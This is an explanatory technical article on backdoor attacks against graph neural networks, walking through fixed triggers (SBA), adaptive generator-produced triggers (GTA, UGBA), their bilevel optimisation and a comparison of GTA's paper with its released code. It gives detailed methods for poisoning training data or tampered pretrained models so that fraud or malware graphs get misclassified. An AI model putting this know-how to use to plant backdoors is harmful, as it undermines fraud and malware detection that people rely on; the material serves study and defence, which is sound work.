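# Adaptive and Generator-Produced Triggers in Graph Neural Network Backdoors

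## What is a graph backdoor, and what makes its trigger adaptive?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes, with edges joining some pairs of them. A graph backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a GNN. The model classifies ordinary inputs normally, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it predicts a class the attacker chose. The trigger is usually a small subgraph (a few nodes and the edges among them). The simplest attacks put the same trigger into every input. An adaptive trigger differs from one input to the next because the attacker computes it from the graph or node it will be added to.

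### Graphs and message passing

Nodes usually have features, stored as a list of numbers. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms, the edges are bonds and the features record chemical properties. In a social network, the nodes are accounts and the features might hold profile data. A GNN combines features and connections through message passing. In each round, it updates every node's vector by merging it with the current vectors of the node's neighbours. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) put many earlier models into this form, with one function to compute messages, another to update nodes and a third, the readout, to turn all the node vectors into a single vector for the graph.

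Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, give a simple version in which each node takes an average:

$$h_v \leftarrow \sigma\big(W \cdot \mathrm{mean}(\{h_v\} \cup \{h_u : u \in N(v)\})\big)$$

Here $h_v$ is the vector of node $v$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, $W$ holds learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Take three nodes in a line, A–B–C, with single features 2, 4 and 0, and let $W$ be 1. After one round A has (2 + 4)/2 = 3, B has (2 + 4 + 0)/3 = 2, and C has (4 + 0)/2 = 2. C's starting value reaches A only in the second round, when A averages in B's new value, which already depends on C. With $K$ rounds, or layers, a node can influence others at most $K$ edges away.

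Now suppose someone attaches a fourth node, with the feature 12, to A. After one round, A's value is (2 + 4 + 12)/3 = 6 instead of 3, although nobody has edited A's own feature or removed any of its edges. On a social network, the fourth node could be a fake account linked to a real one. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023) envisage attaching a trigger this way in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*.

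The vectors from the last round are the node embeddings. In node classification, a classifier labels each node from its embedding. In graph classification, the readout first pools the embeddings, for example by averaging them, and the classifier labels the whole graph from the result. The same problem can take either form. To find fake accounts, for example, one can label the nodes of a whole social network, or extract a small graph of each user and their direct contacts and label that graph.

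Node classification tasks also differ in when the nodes to be labelled join the graph. In the transductive setting, they are present during training, but without labels. In the inductive setting, they are added later, as new users are on a platform, and the model has to generalise to them. An attacker in the inductive setting must therefore prepare a trigger before seeing its targets. Papers use these terms loosely. *Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) uses "inductive" for its graph classification tasks and "transductive" for its node classification tasks, whereas Dai and colleagues work on inductive node classification, so two results labelled "inductive" may be about different tasks.

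### What the attacker wants, and how researchers measure it

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, state two goals for a backdoor attack. The model should assign the attacker's class to any test graph that contains the trigger, and its accuracy on clean graphs should not change. The second goal helps conceal the attack, because a user who finds poor accuracy on clean validation data may never deploy the model.

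Fraud detection shows why someone would plant a backdoor. One dataset in that study represents Bitcoin transactions, which the model labels licit or illicit, and another represents Twitter accounts, which it labels genuine or fake. The attacker's target classes are "licit" and "genuine", so a successful trigger gets a fraudster past a filter that still works on everyone else. Malware detectors face the same threat when they classify a program by its call graph, which records which functions call which. Xi and colleagues attacked classifiers of Windows and Android programs, but they chose the smallest class in each dataset as the target to limit the effect of class imbalance. Their malware results show that the backdoor works, although the experiments were not designed specifically to get malware labelled as harmless.

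Two numbers measure the two goals. Let $f$ be the backdoored model, $y_t$ the attacker's target class, and $G \oplus g$ a graph $G$ carrying the trigger $g$. The attack success rate is the share of trigger-carrying test inputs for which $f(G \oplus g) = y_t$. Zhang and colleagues count only graphs whose true class is not $y_t$, because assigning a graph to its true class is not evidence that the trigger worked. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs for which $f(G)$ equals the true class. (Zhang and colleagues call this "backdoor accuracy" and use "clean accuracy" for a model without a backdoor.) It should be compared with the accuracy of a clean model. On the Twitter data, the clean model's accuracy was 71% and the backdoored model's was 69%.

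A success rate also needs a baseline, because a clean model makes mistakes even when there are no triggers. The clean model of Zhang and colleagues classified 40% of the illicit Bitcoin transactions as licit. In node classification, triggers placed in the same graph can also influence one another, so a test that attaches many at once may misstate the effect of each. *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025) raises this problem and changes its measurement to isolate the triggers.

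### How a backdoor differs from an evasion attack

An evasion attack alters an input so that a model trained in good faith gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, places evasion at the deployment stage, after training. A backdoor attacker acts twice, first to teach the model a link between a trigger and a class, and later to put the trigger into an input. Ordinary data poisoning also interferes with training, but it often aims to make the model worse overall, which a backdoor attacker tries hard to avoid.

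Zhang and colleagues distinguished their backdoor from evasion attacks partly on the grounds that an evasion attack must optimise a different perturbation for each test graph, while their backdoor uses the same trigger for all of them. Adaptive triggers also vary from graph to graph, so the remaining differences are that a backdoor attacker tampers with the model and does the work at a different time. A trigger generator, a network that outputs a trigger for any input, needs training only once. After that, Dai and colleagues needed an average of 0.0017 seconds to attack a node, with no new optimisation.

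The effects of the two attacks can also be hard to separate in the results. When Zhang and colleagues put their trigger into test graphs from COLLAB, a dataset of scientific collaborations, the share that a clean model assigned to the attacker's class rose from 25% to 52%. The full attack, which also put the trigger in the training data, reached 75%. Much of the effect therefore did not require a backdoor. The trigger replaces some of the graph's own connections, which makes any model less accurate, and this model's errors tended to fall in the attacker's class because that class had the most training graphs. On Twitter, the trigger alone raised the share only from 19% to 24%, and nearly all of the attack's success came from the backdoor.

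### The standard fixed trigger

Later papers call Zhang and colleagues' attack SBA (subgraph-based backdoor attack) and use it as the usual example of a fixed trigger. An attacker specifies it by choosing the number of nodes in the trigger, its density, the method for constructing it, and the fraction of training graphs to poison. Density is the number of edges divided by the number of node pairs, so a trigger with $t$ nodes and $e$ edges has density $2e/(t(t-1))$.

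The attacker generates the trigger once with the Erdős–Rényi model, which joins each pair of nodes independently with a fixed probability. To inject it, the attacker picks $t$ of a graph's existing nodes at random and replaces the connections among them with those of the trigger. The attacker does this to a random sample of the training graphs and changes their labels to the target class. The victim then trains the model as usual. Because the poisoned graphs share the trigger and the label, the model learns to associate the two, and injecting the same trigger into a test graph causes the model to predict the target class.

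By default, the study uses a trigger with 20% as many nodes as the average graph and a density of 0.8, and inserts it into 5% of the training graphs. For the Twitter data, whose graphs average 63 nodes, this means inserting a large, dense trigger of 13 nodes, with about 62 of the 78 possible edges, into roughly 49 of the 987 training graphs.

Zhang and colleagues considered joining every pair of trigger nodes but decided against it because a defender could search for complete subgraphs. They also tried two other random models that produce more natural-looking networks, but these worked less well. They suspect that a trigger resembling ordinary subgraphs is harder for the model to learn. The features that make a fixed structural trigger easy for the model to learn thus also make it easier for a defender to spot.

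SBA was designed for graph classification, and it changes only edges. In the original experiments, each node's only feature was its degree (its number of edges), so the features changed along with the edges. Papers on node classification had to adapt the attack. Dai and colleagues use SBA-Samp, which attaches a small random subgraph to the target node and copies the new nodes' features from randomly chosen real nodes. A second version, SBA-Gen, draws the features from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and variance of real nodes' features. A result for "SBA" on a citation network therefore comes from one of these adapted versions.

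### Three levels of adaptation

Triggers fall into three levels according to how much the attacker tailors them. At the lowest level, SBA generates a random trigger and uses it for every input. At the next level, the trigger is still the same for every input, but the attacker searches for one that works well. Xi and colleagues built two such triggers as baselines. One is a complete subgraph whose nodes all share one optimised feature vector. The other has optimised connections and a separate optimised vector for each node. At the highest level, the attacker computes a trigger for each input, as in Xi and colleagues' Graph Trojaning Attack (GTA).

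A fixed trigger is a constant $g$, and optimising it means searching for the $g$ that gives the best average results over many inputs. An adaptive trigger is the output of a function, $g_i = \phi_\omega(G_i)$, where $G_i$ is the input and $\omega$ denotes the function's parameters. The attacker searches for a good $\omega$, and the resulting function produces a trigger for each input, including inputs the attacker has not seen.

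Optimising a trigger and adapting it are separate choices. A rule that copies the target node's features into the trigger nodes, for instance, would adapt the trigger without optimising anything. Varying the trigger is not enough to make it adaptive. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of SBA that draws a new random subgraph of the same size and density for every graph. These triggers were not adaptive, because nothing about a graph determined which one it got. On Twitter they succeeded 81% of the time, against 82% for the fixed trigger. The researchers suspect that the random subgraphs were so alike in structure that the model treated them as one pattern.

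| Trigger | Same for every input? | Optimised? | Computed from the input? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, fixed | Yes | No | No | SBA, by Zhang and colleagues |
| Random, redrawn each time | No | No | No | Variant of SBA, by Zhang and colleagues |
| Optimised, fixed | Yes | Yes | No | Baselines of Xi and colleagues |
| Adaptive | No | Usually | Yes | GTA, by Xi and colleagues |

If GTA beats SBA, the gain could come from optimisation, adaptation or both, because the attacks differ in both respects. Isolating what adaptation adds requires comparing an adaptive trigger with an optimised fixed one, as Xi and colleagues did. The main experiments of Dai and colleagues compare learned triggers with random ones, so they cannot separate the effects of optimisation and adaptation.

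A trigger can also be only partly adaptive. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (2025) always uses three nodes, all connected to each other, with identical features, and its generator sets only those features. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) found that for some graph data, changing the features of existing nodes was enough, without changing any edges.

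Security researchers also call an attacker "adaptive" if the attacker knows the defence and designs around it. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) proposes a defence for GNNs and tests it against such attackers. The two senses are independent, because an attacker can use a fixed trigger or train a generator with or without knowing the defence.

### Two ways to deliver a backdoor

The attacker can release a tampered model or poison the data on which a victim trains.

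Xi and colleagues study the first route. Their attacker takes a clean pretrained GNN, changes its weights, and offers the result for download. The attacker leaves the architecture alone because a user could notice a change by checking the specification. A user then adds a classifier and trains the combination for a new task. The attacker does not know which classifier the user will pick or how the training will go, but has a small share of the task's data, 1% by default. This kind of reuse was already common by 2016, when more than 13.7% of machine-learning repositories on GitHub used at least one pretrained model, according to an estimate the paper cites.

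On the second route, the attacker changes the training data and never touches the model. Dai and colleagues assume an attacker who can see the training graph, attach triggers to a limited number of its nodes and change those nodes' labels. This number, called the poisoning budget, can be small, such as 160 nodes in a citation network of 169,343. They argue that false labels are easy to supply where a platform takes its labels from user reports, as some systems for finding malicious accounts do. The victim then trains a model whose type the attacker does not know.

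*Graph Neural Backdoor* (Yang, Li and Li, 2024) lists third-party training services among the entry points for an attacker. Through such a service, an attacker can both alter the data and choose the loss function that training minimises.

For an adaptive trigger, the routes differ mainly in who sets the weights. An attacker who releases the model can adjust the trigger and weights to fit each other. An attacker who poisons data has to design triggers before the victim's model exists, and so trains a surrogate model to stand in for it. Either route can deliver fixed or adaptive triggers. SBA delivers a fixed trigger through poisoned data, and the attack of Dai and colleagues delivers adaptive triggers the same way. The baselines of Xi and colleagues deliver fixed triggers through a tampered model, and GTA delivers adaptive triggers the same way. When Dai and colleagues compare their attack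 with GTA, they run GTA as a data-poisoning attack with a surrogate model, so the GTA in their results lacks the control over the victim's weights that it was designed to have.

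## How does the Graph Trojaning Attack build a trigger for each graph?

In the Graph Trojaning Attack (GTA), which Xi and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in August 2021, the attacker trains two networks, publishing a tampered encoder and keeping a trigger generator. The encoder is the part of a graph model that turns a graph into a vector, called its embedding. To get a particular graph misclassified, the attacker runs the generator on a region of that graph and replaces the region with the resulting trigger.

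Let $f_{\theta_0}$ be the clean pretrained encoder, $f_\theta$ the tampered one, and $h$ the classifier that a user adds for a new task. As before, $G \oplus g$ is a graph $G$ carrying the trigger $g$, and $y_t$ is the attacker's target class. For every graph in the task, the attacker wants

$$h(f_\theta(G \oplus g)) = y_t \quad \text{and} \quad h(f_\theta(G)) = h(f_{\theta_0}(G))$$

These are the two usual goals of a backdoor, stated for a reused encoder. The attacker cannot optimise for either directly, because the user chooses and trains $h$ only after downloading the encoder.

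### Two losses on embeddings

Xi and colleagues get round the missing classifier by measuring both goals on embeddings instead of predictions. They split the attacker's sample of the task's data, $D$, into the graphs of the target class, $D_t$, and the graphs of all other classes, $D_o$. The attack loss is the average distance between the embedding of a triggered graph from $D_o$ and the embedding of a clean graph from $D_t$:

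$$\ell_{atk}(\theta, g) = \mathbb{E}_{G \in D_o,\ G' \in D_t} \big\| f_\theta(G \oplus g) - f_\theta(G') \big\|_2$$

Suppose two target-class graphs have the embeddings (4, 0) and (6, 0), and a triggered graph has the embedding (1, 0). The distances are 3 and 5, so the loss is 4. A better trigger might move the graph to (5, 0), where both distances and the loss are 1. The loss cannot reach zero here because the two target-class graphs have different embeddings. This hardly matters to the attacker, because any linear classifier that puts (4, 0) and (6, 0) in the target class must also put (5, 0) there, and most other classifiers probably will too.

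The retention loss compares the two encoders on clean graphs:

$$\ell_{ret}(\theta, g) = \mathbb{E}_{G \in D} \big\| f_\theta(G) - f_{\theta_0}(G) \big\|_2$$

When this is close to zero, a classifier trained on the tampered encoder's output will classify clean graphs much as it would with the clean encoder.

### Bilevel optimisation and the one-step look-ahead

The best trigger depends on the model's weights, and the best weights depend on the trigger. Xi and colleagues therefore set up a bilevel optimisation problem, in which one set of variables has to be optimal given that a second set is the solution of another optimisation:

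$$g^* = \arg\min_g \ \ell_{atk}(\theta^*(g),\, g) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(g) = \arg\min_\theta \ \ell_{ret}(\theta, g)$$

The attacker chooses the trigger at the upper level and trains the model at the lower level with that trigger held fixed. A trigger is good if it works on $\theta^*(g)$, the model that training with it would produce, which may differ from the attacker's current model.

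*Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues, 2018) uses the same structure to tune hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training begins. A hyperparameter is good if the model trained with it performs well. In GTA, the trigger takes the place of the hyperparameter.

An exact solution would require the attacker to retrain the model after every small change to the trigger. GTA replaces full training with a single step of gradient descent. If $\xi$ is the size of the step, the model one step ahead is

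$$\theta' = \theta - \xi \nabla_\theta \ell_{ret}(\theta, g)$$

The attacker then works out how a change in the trigger would alter the attack loss of $\theta'$, as a stand-in for $\theta^*(g)$.

A toy problem with one number at each level shows why the look-ahead step helps. Let the trigger be a number $t$ and the model a single weight $w$. Let the lower-level loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(w - t)^2$, so that training always ends at $w = t$, and let the upper-level loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(w - 3)^2$, so that the attacker wants training to end at 3. The solution is $t = 3$. Suppose that currently $w = 0$ and $t = 1$. If the attacker treats $w$ as fixed, the gradient with respect to $t$ is zero, because $t$ does not occur in the upper-level loss, and the attacker can't tell which way to move $t$. With a look-ahead step of $\xi = 0.5$, the weight moves to $w' = 0.5$. Raising $t$ slightly would raise $w'$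 by half as much, so the gradient is $0.5 \times (0.5 - 3) = -1.25$, and the attacker should increase $t$. Full training would have given a gradient of $1 - 3 = -2$, so the single step gives the right direction but understates the slope.

In general the trigger affects the attack loss in two ways. It is part of the input, and it also influences the training step. In an appendix, Xi and colleagues use the chain rule to separate the two effects:

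$$\nabla_g \ell_{atk}(\theta', g) \; - \; \xi\, \nabla^2_{g,\theta}\, \ell_{ret}(\theta, g)\; \nabla_{\theta'} \ell_{atk}(\theta', g)$$

The first term treats $\theta'$ as a constant. The second contains the mixed derivative $\nabla^2_{g,\theta}\, \ell_{ret}$, which measures how changing the trigger would change the direction of training. In the toy problem, the first term was zero, so the whole gradient came from the second.

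The mixed derivative is a matrix with an entry for every pairing of a trigger variable with a weight, and computing all of it would be expensive. The attacker needs only its product with one vector, and can estimate that from two points. Let $\theta^{\pm} = \theta \pm \epsilon \nabla_{\theta'} \ell_{atk}(\theta', g)$ for a very small $\epsilon$. Then

$$\nabla^2_{g,\theta}\, \ell_{ret}(\theta, g)\, \nabla_{\theta'} \ell_{atk}(\theta', g) \approx \frac{\nabla_g \ell_{ret}(\theta^+, g) - \nabla_g \ell_{ret}(\theta^-, g)}{2\epsilon}$$

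*DARTS* (2018), a method for designing neural networks automatically, uses the same look-ahead and estimate, with the network's architecture at the upper level. The estimate reduces the number of operations from the order of $|\alpha||w|$ to the order of $|\alpha| + |w|$, where $|\alpha|$ is the number of architecture variables and $|w|$ the number of weights. With a thousand architecture variables and a hundred thousand weights, that is roughly a hundred thousand operations instead of a hundred million. *Architecture-Aware Minimization (A$^2$M)* (2025) gives the chain-rule derivation for the architecture problem, with the same two terms.

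Setting $\xi = 0$ removes the look-ahead, so the attacker simply alternates between improving the trigger for the current model and improving the model for the current trigger. This takes less computation, but the attacker no longer accounts for how the model will respond to a new trigger.

### From a region to a trigger

The steps so far would also work for a single trigger shared by all graphs. In the adaptive version, the generator takes as input the region $r$ that the trigger will replace, so $g = \phi_\omega(r)$. Applying the chain rule once more turns the gradient with respect to the trigger into a gradient with respect to $\omega$.

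The generator starts from an encoding of each node in the region. Xi and colleagues obtain these encodings from a graph attention network, a GNN that learns how much weight each node should give to each of its neighbours. If $x_j$ holds the features of node $j$, the encoding of node $i$ has the form

$$z_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij} W x_j\Big)$$

where the sum runs over the neighbours of $i$, the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The attacker trains this network beforehand. Because the encodings take in neighbours outside the region, two identical groups of atoms can get different triggers if they sit in different parts of a molecule.

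Next, the generator decides which nodes of the trigger to connect. It multiplies each encoding by a learned matrix $W_c$ and joins two nodes if the cosine of the angle between the resulting vectors is at least 0.5:

$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \frac{(W_c z_i)^\top (W_c z_j)}{\|W_c z_i\|\, \|W_c z_j\|} \geq 0.5, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Suppose a region has three nodes, A, B and C, with encodings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and $W_c$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the encodings unchanged. The cosine is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ for the pairs (A, B) and (B, C), and 0 for (A, C), whose encodings are at right angles. Only the first two pairs pass the threshold, so the trigger is the path A–B–C. The table shows two variations.

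| Encodings of A, B and C | $W_c$ | A–B | B–C | A–C | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) | Identity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | Path |
| (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) | Rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | Triangle |
| (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 0.5) | Identity | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.89 | Triangle |

In the second row, the region is the same, but training has changed $W_c$, which now mixes the two coordinates and brings all three vectors closer together. In the third row, $W_c$ is the identity again, but the region is different and C now resembles A, so the generator joins them. With the same parameters, the generator thus adapts the trigger to the graph, giving one a path and another a triangle.

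The features of the trigger nodes come from a separate layer with its own learned matrix and offset:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \sigma(W_f z_i + b_f)$$

If $W_f$ is the identity, $b_f$ is (−0.5, 0) and $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero, the features in the first example are (0.5, 0) for A, (0.5, 1) for B and (0, 1) for C. The generator's only parameters, written together as $\omega$, are $W_c$, $W_f$ and $b_f$, and it uses the same ones for every node of every graph.

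The cosine rule makes training difficult because a small change to $W_c$ usually moves no cosine across the threshold, so the trigger stays the same and the gradient is zero. Xi and colleagues' released code, *GraphBackdoor*, uses a standard trick for such thresholds. It rounds each edge score to 0 or 1 when building the trigger, but computes gradients as if the rounding had not happened. Training can therefore raise a score of 0.4 that ought to be higher, although the edge appears only once the score passes 0.5.

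### Choosing the region to replace

A trigger can go into a graph in a huge number of ways. Xi and colleagues narrow the choice by always replacing a region with as many nodes as the trigger, which keeps the graph the same size. Of these regions, they look for the one with the smallest edit distance to the trigger, meaning the fewest edges to add or delete. If the trigger is the path A–B–C, three nodes that already form a path need no change, a triangle has to lose one edge, and three unconnected nodes need two new edges.

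Even this search is large, because a five-node trigger can line up with the nodes of a 20-node graph in 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 ways, or about 1.9 million. Finding an exact copy of one graph inside another is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Xi and colleagues adapt VF2, an established algorithm for this problem that matches the trigger's nodes to the graph's nodes one at a time and backtracks when it cannot extend a match. Their version also keeps the best complete match found so far and abandons a partial match once its edit distance is worse than the best match's.

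The edit distance counts only edges, so a close match limits how much the attacker rewires the graph but not how much the features change.

The matching also creates a circular dependence, because the generator computes the trigger from a region, while the search chooses the region by its similarity to the trigger. Xi and colleagues start from a random region, generate a trigger from it, find the region most similar to that trigger, and repeat for a set number of rounds. This process isn't guaranteed to reach a consistent trigger and region, but repeating the region update several times (they suggest five) while holding the generator fixed often made training converge faster.

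### The full training loop

Put together, the attack on a graph classifier runs as follows.

1. The attacker initialises the generator at random and picks a random region in each graph of $D_o$.
2. For each of these graphs, the attacker generates a trigger and updates the region to the closest match.
3. The attacker updates the model's weights by gradient descent on the retention loss, holding the triggers fixed.
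4. The attacker updates the generator with the look-ahead gradient of the attack loss.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 until the losses stop improving.

The attacker can run step 3 several times for each run of step 4 to balance the two losses. After training, attacking a new graph takes only step 2.

Because the model takes only a few training steps for each new trigger, it can drift from the model that full training would produce. To correct this, Xi and colleagues periodically train a model fully with the current triggers, for example every 20 iterations, and continue from there. The look-ahead therefore still requires occasional full retraining.

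A pretrained encoder often comes with a classifier for its original task, and that classifier may no longer fit the altered encoder. Someone who tests the download against its advertised accuracy could notice the mismatch. To prevent this, the attacker can fine-tune the classifier on data from the original task after the loop ends. This step applies only to the published classifier, not to the one that a user adds later.

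### The version for node classification

For node classification, Xi and colleagues give the attacker more access. The attacker can see the whole graph and the complete classifier, so the losses can use predicted classes instead of embeddings. The attacker also chooses the region $r$, so there is no need to search for a matching one.

The goal is to change the prediction for every unlabelled node within $K$ edges of the region, where $K$ is the number of layers in the GNN and so the limit of the trigger's reach. Let $N_K(r)$ be the nodes within that distance, $V_U$ the unlabelled nodes, $f_\theta(v; G)$ the prediction for node $v$ in graph $G$, and $\ell$ a classification loss such as cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives the desired class a high probability. The two losses become

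$$\ell_{atk}(\theta, g) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{v \in N_K(r)}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(v; G \oplus g),\ y_t\big)$$

$$\ell_{ret}(\theta, g) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{v \in V_U \setminus N_K(r)}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(v; G \oplus g),\ f_{\theta_0}(v; G)\big)$$

If a trigger replaces the first three nodes in a line of ten and the GNN has two layers, the attacker wants nodes 4 and 5, which are within the trigger's reach, to move to the target class and nodes 6 to 10 to keep their predictions. The success rate of the original GTA therefore includes nodes at the edge of that reach, where the trigger's influence may be weak. Dai and colleagues study a narrower task, in which the attacker attaches a trigger to one chosen node and needs only that node to change class.

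### How does the backdoor get into the weights?

For graph classification, Xi and colleagues write the retention loss (equation 4 in their paper) as a function of both the weights and the trigger, but they leave the trigger out of the right-hand side, which compares two encoders on clean graphs. If $\theta = \theta_0$, the encoders are identical and the loss is zero, the lowest value a distance can have. The clean model therefore already solves the lower-level problem, whatever the trigger.

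Implementing the equations literally would not produce a backdoor. Gradient descent on the retention loss would not move the model away from its clean weights, and after a periodic reset it would lead back to a model that behaves like the clean one on $D$. Since the retention loss would not depend on the trigger, the mixed derivative would be zero and the look-ahead term would vanish. Only the generator would learn, and it would learn to produce subgraphs that push a clean model's embeddings towards the target class, which is an evasion attack.

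The gap is not due to a typesetting error, because Xi and colleagues gave the same two losses in the first version of the paper, in June 2020, and described the retention loss in words that match the formula. The node-classification version does include the trigger in the retention loss, but this has no effect because the loss covers only nodes more than $K$ edges from the region, and a $K$-layer GNN gives those nodes the same prediction with or without the trigger.

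The appendix on the look-ahead gradient suggests a different lower-level loss, because Xi and colleagues keep the mixed derivative and explain how to estimate it, which would be pointless if it were always zero. The periodic reset also makes sense only if models trained with different triggers differ. The appendix is weak evidence on its own, since its derivation has the same form as in *DARTS*, where the training loss does depend on the upper-level variables. Xi and colleagues may have carried it over without checking that the mixed derivative was still nonzero.

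Xi and colleagues are more direct in their conference slides. They describe putting triggers into graphs from outside the target class and then training the GNN on the "poisoned set", and they call the retention loss just the "loss of GNNs". On this reading, the lower level is ordinary training on data that includes triggered graphs. *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* (2022) likewise describes GTA as using subgraph triggers to poison graphs.

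The released code settles how the backdoor enters the weights, at least in that implementation. *GraphBackdoor* first trains a clean model. It then selects a tenth of the training graphs by default, reserves a region in each for the trigger, and changes their labels to the target class. Call these graphs $P$ and the remaining training graphs $N$. When the program trains the model, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{G \in P} \ell\big(f_\theta(G \oplus g),\ y_t\big) \; + \; \frac{\lambda}{|N|}\sum_{G \in N} \ell\big(f_\theta(G),\ y_G\big)$$

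where $\ell$ is cross-entropy, $y_G$ is the true class of $G$, and $f_\theta$ here includes the classifier. The first sum teaches the model to assign triggered graphs to the attacker's class, and this is where the backdoor comes from. The second keeps the model accurate on clean graphs, as the retention loss should. Since the program averages each sum separately and sets $\lambda$ to 1 by default, the triggered tenth of the data counts as much as the clean nine tenths.

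GTA trains the generator and the model in turns, so each adapts to the other. In the first round, the program trains the generator against the clean model, which amounts to searching for an evasion attack. The model then learns to associate the resulting triggers with the target class, the generator trains again on the altered model, and the cycle repeats. By default, each cycle gives the edge generator and the feature generator 20 updates each and the model 40. As in SBA, the fixed-trigger attack of Zhang and colleagues, the model acquires the backdoor by training on triggered graphs with false labels, but GTA's trigger keeps changing in response to the model.

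We can't tell from the code exactly which lower-level loss Xi and colleagues minimised in their published experiments. They explain in the README that they switched from embeddings to labels to simplify the program, after finding that labels gave similar results. A natural embedding version would train the weights on $\ell_{ret} + \lambda\, \ell_{atk}$, so that the model also learns to move triggered graphs towards the target class. The retention loss would then be needed to stop the model from bringing the attack loss down to zero by giving every graph the same embedding, which would ruin its accuracy. The mixed derivative would also generally be nonzero, so the look-ahead would make sense. This is a reconstruction, but it fits the appendix, the slides and the code, while the printed equation fits none of them.

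### What the released code leaves out

Xi and colleagues invite researchers to use *GraphBackdoor* when comparing new attacks or defences with GTA. A later paper's results for "GTA" may therefore come from this program, which differs from the published method at nearly every step.

| Step | Published method | Released code, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Pretrained attention network | Connections and summed features within two edges |
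| Trigger edges | Cosine rule | Three-layer network with a threshold of 0.5 |
| Trigger features | One layer | Three-layer network |
| Location | Most similar region, updated during training | Randomly chosen nodes, then fixed |
| Objective | Distances between embeddings | Cross-entropy on labels |
| Generator's gradient | One-step look-ahead | Current model only ($\xi = 0$) |

Some of these changes alter what the trigger adapts to. The program deletes the edges inside the chosen region and sets its features to zero before computing the generator's input, so the generator's output depends on the region's surroundings and not on the features being replaced. The edge network also takes rows of the adjacency matrix (a table of which nodes are connected), padded to the size of the largest graph in the dataset. Renumbering a graph's nodes can therefore change its trigger, which could not happen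 with the cosine rule, and the network cannot process a graph larger than that size.

A more serious problem affects the edges. The default GNN in the release converts each adjacency matrix into a separate graph object before using it, which cuts the matrix off from the gradient calculation. The rounding trick described above then has no gradient to pass on, so the edge network keeps its random initial weights through all 20 updates in each cycle. Its output still varies from graph to graph, so the edges are adaptive, but training optimises only the trigger's features and the model itself.

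An unmodified run can still produce a working backdoor, because the model can learn to recognise the features and whatever edges the random network generates. However, such a run does not test learned trigger structure. Testing that with this code requires rewriting the GNN so that gradients reach the adjacency matrix.

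## How is a trigger generator trained when the attacker can only poison data?

An attacker who can only poison data has to design triggers before the victim trains the model. The attacker therefore trains the generator against a surrogate model, and can't correct anything after releasing the poisoned graph.

Dai and colleagues train their generator this way in UGBA (Unnoticeable Graph Backdoor Attack):

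1. The attacker chooses a few nodes of the training graph to poison and gives them the target class as their label.
2. The attacker trains a surrogate model and a trigger generator in turns.
3. The attacker uses the finished generator to attach a trigger to each chosen node, and releases the graph.
4. The victim trains a model on it.
5. When a new node joins the graph, the attacker can run the generator on it and attach the result.

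### Predicting what the victim will learn

The surrogate in UGBA is a two-layer graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard GNN that averages each node's vector with those of its neighbours and then applies learned weights. Let $V$ be all nodes in the training graph, $V_L$ those with genuine labels and $V_P$ the poisoned ones. Let $x_v$ be the features of node $v$, $\phi_\omega(x_v)$ the trigger that the generator computes from them, and $v \oplus g$ the node $v$ with trigger $g$ attached. The surrogate $f_\theta$ minimises

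$$L_s(\theta, \omega) = \sum_{v \in V_L} \ell\big(f_\theta(v),\ y_v\big) + \sum_{v \in V_P} \ell\big(f_\theta(v \oplus \phi_\omega(x_v)),\ y_t\big)$$

where $\ell$ is cross-entropy, $y_v$ the genuine label and $y_t$ the target class. The first sum is ordinary training, and the second adds the poisoned nodes with their false labels. Unlike the retention loss that Xi and colleagues printed for GTA, $L_s$ depends on the trigger, so a different trigger produces a different model.

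The generator has to make triggers that work on that model:

$$\min_\omega \ L_g(\theta^*(\omega), \omega), \quad \text{where} \quad L_g(\theta, \omega) = \sum_{v \in V} \ell\big(f_\theta(v \oplus \phi_\omega(x_v)),\ y_t\big)$$

and $\theta^*(\omega)$ is the result of minimising $L_s$ with the generator fixed. This is again a bilevel problem, but the lower level now imitates someone else's training.

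That limits what the attacker can usefully put in $L_s$. *GraphBackdoor*, the released code for GTA, gives the triggered graphs half of the total weight in the loss. UGBA gives a poisoned node the same weight as a genuinely labelled node, because an unsuspecting victim would do the same. If the attacker gave poisoned nodes extra weight, the surrogate would learn the backdoor more easily than the victim's model will, and the triggers would seem more effective on the surrogate than they would be on the victim's model.

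The two losses also cover different nodes. The surrogate is trained with triggers only on $V_P$, which may contain 160 nodes, while the generator is trained on every node in the training graph. A generator trained only on the poisoned nodes could learn triggers that work on those nodes but fail on new ones.

### From one node's features to a trigger

UGBA's generator is simpler than GTA's. It is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network with no message passing, followed by two learned matrices:

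$$h_v = \mathrm{MLP}(x_v), \qquad X_v = W_f h_v, \qquad A_v = W_a h_v$$

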